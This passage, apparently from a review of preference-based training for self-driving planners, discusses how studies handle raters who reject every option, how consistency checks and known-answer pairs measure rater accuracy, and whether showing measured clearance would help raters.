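This experiment supports asking raters for reasons as a way to produce driving that people like. The evidence for fewer collisions is weak, partly because there were few drives and the failures included running out of time. A reason also could not correct a danger that the rater had not noticed.

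### Letting raters decline to choose

Several of these studies let raters refuse to pick a winner, but they handled the refusals differently. Seneviratne and colleagues dropped "both bad" pairs. The program can still learn that a bad path is bad if the annotator compared it with a good one. But if all four paths are bad, every comparison is dropped and all four have zero wins. Taken literally, the tie rule would then make the copying method imitate the path drawn from the annotator's direction, even though the annotator had called it bad. Removing such scenes would avoid this but would also discard evidence about situations in which every option looked dangerous.

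Cao and colleagues kept the evidence from rejected clips by counting the recorded drive as the winner when annotators rejected all five versions. This works only if the recording shows good driving, and it assumes that the real driver did better than every rejected version. Sun and colleagues offered a "not sure" answer for scenes where the evidence was inconclusive, and human reviewers handled the cases that automatic checks left unresolved.

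None of them trained planners with and without these options to compare their crash rates. Dropping difficult cases can also make labels look better than they are. After Sun and colleagues removed the scenes their annotators disagreed on, one AI model's accuracy at predicting the labels rose from 72% to 100%. The remaining scenes were easier, and the removed ones may include the near misses that are hardest to judge.

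### Repeating pairs and planting known answers

Showing a rater the same pair of clips twice measures consistency. If the two answers are independent and match 82% of the time, the rater chooses their usual answer about 90% of the time (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). A program could use this to set b, the consistency parameter in the preference model, separately for each rater. But a rater who picks the safer clip 90% of the time would have the same repeat rate as one who picks the more dangerous clip 90% of the time.

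Pairs with a known answer can separate those two raters. Existing studies have used easy pairs, such as a normal drive and one that hits a guardrail, as entry tests. These tests screen out inattentive people but show little about how well a person can distinguish two similar near misses. Sun and colleagues plan calibration rounds and consistency checks for future annotators, but they have not yet tested how these measures affect planners.

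A more demanding version would simulate each drive thousands of times to estimate its crash rate, then include pairs in which the less smooth clip has the lower rate among those shown to raters. A rater who got 30 of 40 such pairs right would have an estimated accuracy of 75%, with a plausible range of about 60% to 86%. If the errors followed a pattern, such as always overestimating gaps to motorcycles, a program could correct for it. The simulated crash rates would be only as accurate as the simulator's assumptions about how often a child runs out or a driver looks away.

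### Showing measured clearance

Researchers could also display the measured gap or the time to collision beside each clip. This would address the misread merge in the earlier example, where a clearance of 0.2 looked like 0.9. Waymo's tool gave raters some of this help by showing maps and the positions of other road users. Seneviratne and colleagues had laser measurements but used them only for evaluation. Neither study tested whether seeing measurements improves raters' choices or the planner that learns from them.

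The display could also make the raters' answers less useful, because if they always choose the larger number, the program could have used the measurement without asking them. Their answers would be more useful where the measurements conflict, for example when a car passes a cyclist 1.5 metres away at 50 kilometres an hour in one clip and 1 metre away at 20 in the other. Showing only the gap might lead raters to choose the faster clip, so the display would need to include speed. Even then, raters could not tell from the measured gap to a parked van whether a child was standing behind it.
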